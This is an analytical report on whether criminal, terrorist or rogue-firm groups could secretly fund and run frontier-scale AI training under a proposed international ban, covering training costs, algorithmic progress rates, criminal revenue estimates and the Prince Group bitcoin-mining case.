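# Could criminal and other non-state groups fund and run frontier-scale AI training under a ban?

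## The claim, the groups and the ban it supposes

Researchers and campaign groups have proposed an international ban on building AI systems much more capable than today's. A common objection is that such a ban would stop only law-abiding developers, while criminals, terrorists or rogue companies would carry on in secret and end up with the most powerful AI. Their chances depend on whether they could get enough money, chips, electricity and skilled staff, and keep the work secret.

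### How developers build a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, known as weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by running a training program that adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text and other raw data, at great cost. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the pre-trained model on a smaller set of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests, usually at a small fraction of the cost.

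Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) attribute much of the past decade's AI progress to compute and say that using more of it is likely to produce a more advanced model. The usual measure of training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, written as a power of ten. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion operations.

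Frontier-scale training means training with about as much compute as the most capable models of the day used. Developers do it on specialised chips. One widely used data-centre chip, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second and serves as a unit for comparing others (an "H100-equivalent"). A single H100 running at full speed would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. As of late 2025, the largest published estimate for any model was about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much. Such estimates normally cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, and leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts.

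Once a model has been trained, its weights are easy to copy, and running it takes far less computing than training it did. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. A developer can also copy part of a stronger model's ability by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. A group that wants capable AI therefore has options other than building its own.

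### The argument, and who makes it

Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. A ban binds the companies and laboratories that obey the law, so they stop training stronger models.
2. Some criminal, terrorist or corporate group has both the means and the motive to train in secret.
3. That group then holds the strongest AI in the world.
4. This is more dangerous than having no ban, so the ban raises the risk that its authors want to lower.

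Nobody disputes that law-abiding companies would stop training under a ban. The argument depends on two other claims, that some group could train in secret and that this group would then have the strongest AI.

The plainest published version of the claim is in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a reply to a petition to prohibit artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The essay adapts the old slogan against gun control: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it." Its list of outlaws starts with China, followed by North Korea and Iran. Criminal organisations and terrorist groups come last, with a sentence about leaked code and underground labs, and the essay doesn't estimate what such a lab would need. The slogan also fits ASI only loosely, because guns already exist in great numbers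 and an outlaw only has to get hold of one, which is closer to downloading a model than to training one.

Most people who make the objection have other countries in mind, though Assured (2023) put cyber criminals beside nation-states among those whom a pause by the leading companies could help. The investor Bill Ackman warned in March 2023 that a six-month pause would give "the bad guys" six more months, and Business Insider's *Bill Ackman warns pausing AI development will help the 'bad guys'* (2023) makes clear that he meant America's enemies. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, argues that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports the fear that research would go underground or to "less trustworthy state actors".

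The same was true in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace. In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump objects that China would catch up, and the owner of a security firm doubts that any restriction can hold unless China, the United States and the major labs negotiate it together. The people quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* worry about rival companies.

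Supporters of a ban largely accept the point about states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A deal between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Much of what critics say is aimed at a one-sided ban, such as the one Mindplex imagines "the West" imposing. If China joined the agreement, a good part of their objection would no longer apply, leaving the problems of holdout states, secret state projects and non-state groups.

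Another common reply to the objection applies only to governments. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger would have little reason to defect, since they do not want to die either. This argument does not apply to a terrorist group that would welcome mass death, so for such a group the case for a ban has to rest on its lack of means to carry out frontier-scale training.

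Published opinions on whether such groups would have the means are brief. In *Mitigating pause failures*, the campaign group PauseAI thinks non-state actors are unlikely to gather enough resources in secret for at least a decade after the big technology companies could build human-level AI. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, which also favours a ban, concedes that the resources required could shrink until terrorists and other non-state groups could build superintelligence, and treats this as a reason to act early. The two positions are compatible, since in both the threat depends on how fast costs fall. Bernabei and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that criminal networks and terrorist groups might train their own models or fine-tune released ones. They draw the opposite lesson to Mindplex's and conclude that governments should coordinate to keep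 chips away from such groups.

### Which groups count

Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, uses that term for individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and other malicious groups. His worry is misuse of models that already exist, which anyone can use at the frontier for several hundred dollars. Secret training is a much heavier undertaking, and lone individuals can be set aside. Four kinds of group remain:

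- Trafficking organisations, which earn their money by moving drugs, people, weapons or other contraband.
- Cybercrime and scam networks, such as ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, and large online-fraud operations.
- Terrorist groups, which use violence for political or religious ends and may want destruction with no profit in it.
- Rogue firms: companies with lawful origins that train above the limit in secret or in open defiance of the ban.

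Unlike the other groups, a rogue firm may already own chips and employ AI researchers when the ban begins. It also has a financial motive to defy the ban, even if it means no harm. ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* says a company with large investments and future revenue to protect would be unlikely to obey an order to pause. PauseAI expects a ban to weaken that motive by removing the business incentive. This is partly right, because a firm could hardly advertise a model that was illegal to make, but it could still use one internally.

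This report does not count hackers who work for a government as a non-state group, even when they steal money as criminals do. A state can give them funds, buildings, electricity and protection from the police, all of which a secret training project would need. The achievements of North Korea's hacking units are evidence of what a state can organise, so they serve here only as a comparison. Scher and colleagues treat covert state-backed projects as a threat in their own right, alongside countries outside the agreement.

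The line between state and non-state groups is not always clear. In a reply published with Chan's essay, Qi Haotian points out that models, talent and cloud services move between state and non-state hands, and that private companies often fall between the two. A gang that a government merely tolerates still has to pay for its own chips and power. If the government starts to supply them, the project becomes a state project, even if it is still the gang's in name.

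### The ban in question

A claim about what outlaws could do under a ban needs a particular ban to test it against. The MIRI draft is useful because it gives numbers. It is a proposal only, and its authors say that the political will for it does not yet exist. They envisage a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that nearly every other country would join. These are its main terms, with the time that 16 H100s would need to reach each compute limit:

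| Activity | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight | Up to about a week |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than about ten weeks |
| Holding a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility | – |
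| Running existing models | Allowed | – |

The times assume that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format. Scher and colleagues give the figures for 10^22 and 10^24, and the fine-tuning figure follows from them.

For a run in the monitored band, the developer's government must hand over the training code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The lower limit on post-training, which includes fine-tuning, exists because of models that predate the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, and aim only to prevent large modifications. The coalition can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

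The chip rules are meant to make the training rules enforceable. Within 120 days, each country must find its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, bring them into declared facilities and enter them in a chip registry that lists location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the registry at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of these chips. Smaller sets can stay in private hands, unmonitored, as long as nobody links them together. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. This definition covers dispersed training, in which one run is spread over many small sites joined by ordinary internet links. Inspectors would still have to find undeclared clusters, which Scher and colleagues admit gets harder as the clusters get smaller.

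The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed limit on compute would allow more capable models every year.

### Breaking the limit, matching the best, surpassing the best

The objection treats "training in secret" as a single feat. Under the MIRI terms it covers three targets of very different size:

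- (a) breaking the legal limit, which takes anything above 10^24 FLOP for a new model, and less for fine-tuning or for an unreported run;
- (b) matching the best existing models, which took up to about 5×10^26 FLOP by late 2025;
- (c) surpassing them.

A small group could commit some violations of type (a). Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, are legal to own without registration and could pass the monitoring threshold in about a week. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is feasible, but say that reaching 10^24 FLOP on the same chips would be "somewhat impractical". The chips would take about a thousand years to reach 5×10^26 FLOP.

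A clearly illegal training run can still produce a model that isn't worth having. Suppose a gang secretly trains a model with 1.1×10^24 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4×10^24 for its R1 model and OpenAI about 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, and both are free to download. The gang would have spent money and risked arrest to train a model with roughly a quarter of the compute used for either of these. With methods of the same quality, its model would probably be weaker. Better methods could close the gap with R1 after a little over a year of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave room for such progress.

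So (a) alone is not enough to support the objection. If a few gangs owned illegal models worse than the free ones, the ban would have an enforcement problem, but outlaws would not hold the strongest AI. The objection needs (b) or (c), and (b) supports only a weaker version of it, because companies could keep running their existing models under the ban and an outlaw group that matched them would only draw level. It would still be bad for such a group to have a frontier model with no supervision and no safeguards except those it chose.

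A ban would help an illicit group in one respect. Today, a group trying to match the best models has to keep up with improvements every few months. A ban would stop those improvements, so the group could wait until it could afford to match them, if the cost kept falling. Surpassing the best models would be harder, because nobody would have published how to do it. The group would need more compute than the largest companies had used before the ban, or better methods than they had found, and it would have to develop those methods in secret.

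## What a frontier model costs, and how fast the cost falls

Matching the largest known training run would take about $1.1 billion of chip time for the final run alone. Developers have typically spent several times as much on research before the final run. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, and a ban would slow that fall, so a group's chances depend on when it tries as well as how much it can spend.

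### The price of the final run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so researchers estimate it from the compute. Denain and Wu (2026) use a simple formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the money and computing power behind AI.

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

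Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the FLOP by it gives the number of chip-hours to pay for.

For chip speed, Denain and Wu take 9.89×10^14 FLOP a second, the top speed of an H100 in a 16-bit number format. They put utilisation at 15% to 35% for pre-training and the rental price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, each chip does about 8.9×10^17 operations an hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 1.1 million chip-hours, and the cost of larger runs rises in proportion:

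| Final run (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour | Cost at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.1 million | $2.2 million | $1.2–5.6 million |
| 10^25 | 11 million | $22 million | $12–56 million |
| 10^26 | 112 million | $225 million | $120–560 million |
| 5×10^26 | 560 million | $1.1 billion | $0.6–2.8 billion |

The last column pairs the best utilisation with the lowest price and the worst utilisation with the highest price, so the real uncertainty from these two causes is probably narrower than the range shown.

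The MIRI draft assumes training at half of top speed in an 8-bit format, which is more favourable to a secret developer. This gives about four times as much work per hour as the table's main column, so the largest run would cost about $280 million. Some companies do train in 8-bit, as the Chinese developer MiniMax did with its M2 model, but a secret team with improvised equipment would probably struggle to reach half of top speed.

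The table uses rental prices, which include electricity and the network between the chips. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that renting hardware to train leading models costs about twice as much, on average, as the energy and wear on hardware the developer owns. But an owner has to buy the whole cluster before the run starts, and gets the lower price only by reusing the chips or selling them afterwards. A group that couldn't rent openly would have to pay that larger sum upfront.

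Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of the most expensive final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and expected it to pass $1 billion by 2027. At rental prices, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP already costs that much. A run of that size may no longer be the largest, but companies have become reluctant to disclose their compute, and there appears to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. The bottom row of the table is therefore probably too low for the current frontier.

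### The research before the run

These prices leave out the experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models that come before the final run. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the total goes on final runs at three companies. They used an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI. For MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, they used the spending on research and development (R&D) compute that both companies disclosed when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

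| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $500 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

If a run of 5×10^26 FLOP took up the same share of its developer's budget, the whole project would cost about $5 billion at MiniMax's ratio and $12 billion at OpenAI's. These estimates are rough because the shares cover everything a company released over a year, and some of each year's research benefits later models. A group that wanted a single model could skip some of that work.

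A group could leave out more of the research if it had someone to copy. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale, while a follower can read about them in papers, hear rumours, study how a finished model behaves or train on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to spend its money. If copying saves much, followers should devote a larger share of their compute spending to final runs. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding their training runs lowers it to about 12%, though that figure is too low because the total still includes the research on Hailuo. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

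The two Chinese budgets are still the best evidence on cheap projects. One company spent $141 million on compute in a year and the other spent $216 million, and each produced a series of models good enough to sell. But their models used much less compute than the largest ones. At the table's main prices, $27 million to $32 million buys 1.2 to 1.4×10^25 FLOP, about a fortieth of the largest known run, and each company spread that over several models. Copying can reduce research costs, but it doesn't make chip time cheaper, so a follower that wanted to use 5×10^26 FLOP would still have to pay the $1.1 billion.

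Compute is also only part of the budget. Epoch AI analyzed company accounts and found that R&D compute made up about 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Staff accounted for another 15% and 23%, respectively. Cottier and colleagues had earlier found that staff made up a larger share of costs at the American companies. For models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, they attributed 29% to 49% of development cost to researchers' pay (including equity), 47% to 67% to hardware, and 2% to 6% to energy. An illicit group would save on marketing and customer service, but it would still need researchers.

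### What a leading company spends

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. Not all of this was for building models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks the sum down as follows:

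- $2.38 billion for running Claude for paying customers;
- at most about $640 million for free access;
- at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

The second and third figures are the outlet's estimates, and the company doesn't say how it splits the last sum between training and other research.

Spending has kept rising since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. The quarterly figure again includes the cost of serving customers. If research and internal use still took about two-thirds, they cost about $6.6 billion that quarter.

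An outlaw group would have few customers or none, so only the research part is a fair comparison. That part is better evidence of the cost of leading than of the minimum cost of one model, because it pays for a range of models and for work on their successors. In six months Anthropic spent at least 27 times as much on research compute and internal use as Z.ai had spent on R&D compute in a year. Anthropic's revenue over those six months was $16.3 billion, and it ended the period with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A group that wanted to surpass the best models could not save on research by copying, as a follower can.

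### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute falls like this to chips that perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer operations to reach the same result.

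They express this as a chain of two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of compute *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on the chips available. That compute gives a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), which depends on the algorithms. Both functions improve over time, with two consequences:

- The access effect: a given level of performance needs a smaller investment each year, so more groups can afford it.
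- The performance effect: a given investment buys a better model each year, and this is as true for the largest developers as for everyone else.

The objection to a ban relies on the access effect. The performance effect is why small developers haven't overtaken large ones. By the time a small developer can afford to train last year's best model, the large ones have used the same improvements to train a better one.

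The leaders also keep raising their budgets. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI paper (Rahman 2026), gives the current rates. Each year, chips deliver 1.37 times as many operations per dollar and pre-training algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, so a fixed budget goes about 4.1 times as far. Spending on the largest runs has meanwhile grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. The leaders get the same efficiency gains and also spend more, so a group with a fixed budget falls further behind every year even as it trains better models.

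Pilz and colleagues point out that people learn about new methods at different times, which this comparison ignores. The largest companies make many of the discoveries and increasingly keep them to themselves. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019, but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders get these methods late, through leaks, from staff who change jobs, or by finding them independently.

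### How fast algorithms improve

Improvements in algorithms account for most of the yearly fall in cost, but researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms are improving. The older estimate, a threefold fall each year, comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and the MIRI draft uses the same figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes similar figures of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and about threefold from a study of AI prices.

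More recent work gives higher rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their results on 38 tests. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, they assumed this relationship:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the model's ability, *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its methods. *k* is how much ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. Ho and colleagues estimated an average *k* of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. They used Llama because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain without better methods, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. So the compute needed for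 a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

The plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of a factor of 4 a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Ho and colleagues don't know why the two differ so much. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the rate was about 9.

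A group that wants to match an existing model has an easier task than the leaders, because it can learn from what they did. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each level, the author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The compute requirement falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

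The 60× estimate is fragile. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates for single levels that range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. One commenter suspected that two models had distorted the result, because their developers were thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both models, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew that criticism.

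Another problem is that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the standard tests. Newer "reasoning" models also do more computing each time they answer a question, which moves some of the cost from training to use. The data are also thinnest at the top. At the three highest levels with enough data to draw a line, each line joined only two models, and the rates were between 2 and 11. The author's overall estimate for catching up is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The commenter expected somewhat slower progress but agreed that 3 was too low.

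Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It also offers two reasons why groups may not benefit equally. Much of the gain may come from better training data, some of it written by stronger models, and a group without good data would miss that gain. Some improvements also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16. If this pattern holds for much larger models, small runs gain less than the headline rates suggest. That is very uncertain, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the size of a frontier run.

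For a group trying to catch up, the cost seems to have fallen by a factor of roughly 6 to 20 a year in recent years. A factor of 3 is probably too low, and 60 is more than the evidence supports.

### How long a group would have to wait

Suppose a group can spend $5 million on a final training run and wants a model as good as one that takes 10^26 FLOP and $225 million to train today. The cost has to fall by a factor of 45. If it falls by a factor of 4.1 each year, this takes log 45 ÷ log 4.1, or about 2.7 years.

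Rahman assumes much slower progress under a ban like MIRI's. Chips would improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, so each year a fixed budget would go only about 1.6 times as far as the year before. The same fall in price would then take about 8 years. The table shows how long price falls would take at these and other rates, including the fall in the cost of the largest known run from $1.1 billion to $5 million.

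| Scenario | Algorithms, per year | Chips, per year | $225 million to $5 million | $1.1 billion to $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, older estimate | 3× | 1.37× | 2.7 years | 3.8 years |
| No ban, Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.37× | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| No ban, MIRI author's catch-up rate | 20× | 1.37× | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Ban, Rahman's assumption | 1.5× | 1.06× | 8 years | 12 years |
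| Ban, faster algorithms | 3× | 1.06× | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| Ban, no progress in algorithms | 1× | 1.06× | 65 years | 93 years |

All these waits cover only the cost of the final training run. If a whole project, including research, cost $5 billion to $12 billion today, that cost would take 15 to 17 years to fall to $5 million at Rahman's rates under a ban.

The results depend heavily on how much a ban would slow algorithmic progress, which nobody has measured. Rahman chose the rates after corresponding with the people who wrote the MIRI draft. The draft is meant to stop progress in algorithms and chips completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. So the 50% is a judgement, made by people who favour the ban, about how well it would work.

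Progress would probably slow a lot under the draft's ban on research into better training methods. Most of the people who now do this research work for companies that would obey the ban. Researchers could no longer test ideas in very large runs, which may be the only way to find the improvements that matter most at that scale. Any methods developed in secret would also have to reach the group trying to use them. Pilz and colleagues found that outsiders already get new methods late. That delay would grow if publishing a new method were a crime.

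But Rahman starts from the older estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, and progress may well be faster. Slowing from threefold to a 50% improvement a year means going from about 1.6 doublings to about 0.6, so the assumption is that a ban would remove a little under two-thirds of the pace. If followers are improving 20-fold a year, or 4.3 doublings, and a ban slowed them in the same proportion, they would still improve about threefold a year. The "faster algorithms" row shows this case, in which the cost of the $225 million run falls to $5 million in a little over three years.

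The slowdown would probably also be uneven. When the ban began, companies would have many methods that outsiders had not yet learned. Some would leak, and researchers who lost their jobs would take others with them. Costs could therefore keep falling quickly for a few years, with the decline slowing only once outsiders had used up these methods. A wait of three to eight years for the $225 million run seems a fairer estimate than eight alone.

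Slower progress would help a secret developer by making longer training runs worthwhile. Rahman calculates that training for much longer than about four and a half months makes little sense today, because a project that started later with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget would overtake the first one. With slower progress under the ban, that limit would rise to about two years. The group could then spread the same compute over a longer run and buy about a fifth as many chips, but it would have to stay hidden for longer.

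### Waiting for a frontier that stands still

Pilz and colleagues describe how the gap between leaders and everyone else closes once a technology reaches a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, spending more gained the leaders little, while access kept getting cheaper for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues had technical and practical limits in mind, but a ban would have a similar effect. It would hold law-abiding leaders at a fixed level while access continued to get cheaper for others, though more slowly.

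A ban would make a large difference to a group that could wait. Without one, a group with a fixed budget falls further behind the leaders each year, by a factor of about 3.5. Under a ban, it would instead gain on them by a factor of 1.6 a year, or roughly 100 over ten years. If that rate continued, the same budget would buy the equivalent of twice the frontier's compute about 18 months after the group caught up.

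This last step is the least certain. Most of the 1.6 comes from better algorithms, and a group that is still catching up can use many that the companies developed before the ban. Beyond the frontier, there would be none left to copy. A group that found no new methods would have only the 6% a year from better chips, and at that rate the same budget would buy twice as much computing after about 12 years.

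The date of the ban would also matter. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projects about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80. As more teams train such models, more people learn how, and it becomes harder to keep the methods from spreading. A later ban would also freeze the frontier at a higher and more expensive level, which would take an outlaw longer to match. But until the ban began, today's level of ability would keep getting cheaper at the faster rate. By Rahman's figures, its cost falls about as much in one year without a ban as in three years with one.

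## What criminal and terrorist groups can spend

A few criminal industries take in as much in a year as a whole frontier project would cost, which is perhaps $5 billion to $12 billion. A single organisation earns less, and the amount is much less certain. Its leader could put only part of that money into a computing project.

### Estimates of income

Nobody audits a cartel. Researchers infer its income from drug consumption, traced payments or victims' losses, and officials and journalists then repeat the results for years, often without the caveats. These are yearly figures, except for the Islamic State's reserves:

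| Group | Estimate | Year | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Mexican cartels, drug exports to the United States | $6.6 billion | About 2010 | Reasonable method, but old |
| Sinaloa cartel | About $3 billion | 2012 | A rough share of the figure above |
| Jalisco cartel | None with a clear method | – | – |
| Ransomware gangs, worldwide | $814 million | 2024 | Good, probably a little low |
| South-East Asian scam networks | $50–75 billion | Published 2025 | Weak, passed from report to report |
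| Islamic State at its height | Up to $1.9 billion | 2014 | Fair |
| Islamic State more recently | $10–25 million in reserves | About 2024 | Rests on governments' intelligence |
| Hezbollah, from Iran | $700 million to over $1 billion | 2018 and 2025 | Official claims, no published method |

The cartel figures come from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which based them on US drug consumption and the prices wholesalers paid. *Cocaine Incorporated* (2012), by the journalist Patrick Radden Keefe, attributed 40% to 60% of RAND's total to Sinaloa. It also quoted a US Justice Department estimate of $18 billion to $39 billion for Mexican and Colombian groups together, a wide range that reflects how uncertain these figures are. Fentanyl has changed the trade since then, and Sinaloa's factions have been fighting each other since 2024. Press figures of tens of billions of dollars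 for Jalisco usually describe its supposed wealth, not its income.

Ransomware income is easier to measure because victims pay in cryptocurrency, and every payment appears on a public ledger. Chainalysis, a firm that traces such payments, counted $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. It misses payments to addresses it hasn't identified, so it tends to revise its totals upwards. Even so, all ransomware gangs together took in less in 2024 than one frontier training run would cost.

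The scam networks of Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are much richer. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that victims in East and South-East Asia lost $18 billion to $37 billion to online fraud in 2023. The higher range in the table appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), but prosecutors took it from a research consultancy's report, which in turn cited "some estimates". According to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*, Americans lost at least $10 billion to these networks in 2024. The industry clearly earns tens of billions of dollars, but many separate groups share the money.

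Heißner and colleagues at King's College London (2017) estimated that the Islamic State's income was up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. Most of the money came from taxes, oil and confiscated property, and income fell as the group lost territory. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, gets much of its money from Iran. If Iran also paid for a Hezbollah training project, it would be a state project.

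### The case against the Prince Group

The Prince Group of Cambodia may be the closest documented case of a criminal organisation running large-scale computing. Chen Zhi founded it around 2015 as a conglomerate with interests in property, banking and consumer services, and it grew to more than 100 businesses in over thirty countries. On 14 October 2025, a court in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment charging Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors also filed a civil action to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice called it the largest forfeiture action in its history in *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. Chen disputes the charges, and no American court has tried them.

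Prosecutors allege that the group ran at least ten walled compounds where trafficked workers carried out "pig-butchering" scams under threat of violence. In these scams, a stranger wins the victim's trust over weeks or months of online chat, then persuades them to put cryptocurrency into a fake investment. In two of the group's "phone farms", 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social-media accounts.

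The best-known figure for the group's income comes from one of Chen's associates, who boasted in 2022 that the group had been earning over $30 million a day in 2018, or about $11 billion a year, from scams and related crimes. He may have exaggerated. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a 2025 report in which prosecutors give estimates of $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year for Cambodia's whole scam industry. The group alone would have had to take in well over half that amount seven years earlier. Investigators have tied much smaller sums to particular victims. One network in New York moved more than $18 million from over 250 people in about 15 months.

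Prosecutors also say the group put stolen money into bitcoin mining, in which computers race to solve a numerical puzzle and the winner earns new coins. The group's Lubian operation had sites in China and Iran and was for a time the world's sixth-largest bitcoin miner. A second company, Warp Data, mined in Laos and had a subsidiary in Texas. It received over $60 million from one of the group's shell companies between November 2022 and March 2023.

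Newly mined coins have no criminal history, so the mines laundered money as well as earning it. Chen allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost", since victims had paid for everything. Investigators traced more than 20,000 newly mined bitcoin through accounts held by two shell companies between May 2019 and May 2020. The coins in Lubian's wallets are a poor guide to how much it mined, because only 30% of what reached four of its addresses was newly mined. At most mines the share is 80% to 90% or more, and the FBI takes the low figure as a sign that the group was mixing in other money.

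If the allegations are true, a criminal group can buy specialised machines in bulk, house them in several countries and run them for years. Most accounts of underground AI labs have less evidence than this. But mining bitcoin is much easier than training AI. Mining machines perform one fixed calculation, which is useless for training AI, and they hardly need to communicate with each other. Mining was also legal in many places, so Lubian could trade under its own name. A mine starts earning coins soon after someone switches it on, whereas a secret training run earns nothing until it has produced a useful model.

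### What happened to the money

Chen's group seems to have lost the bitcoin almost five years before the indictment. On 29 December 2020, someone emptied Lubian's wallets of 127,272 coins in two hours, according to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ* (2026). The coins were then worth $3.5 billion. In the following years, the group sent about 1,500 messages through the blockchain, offering the thief a reward for returning the coins. American prosecutors have never explained how the government got them. A Chinese state agency claimed in November 2025 that the United States had carried out the hack.

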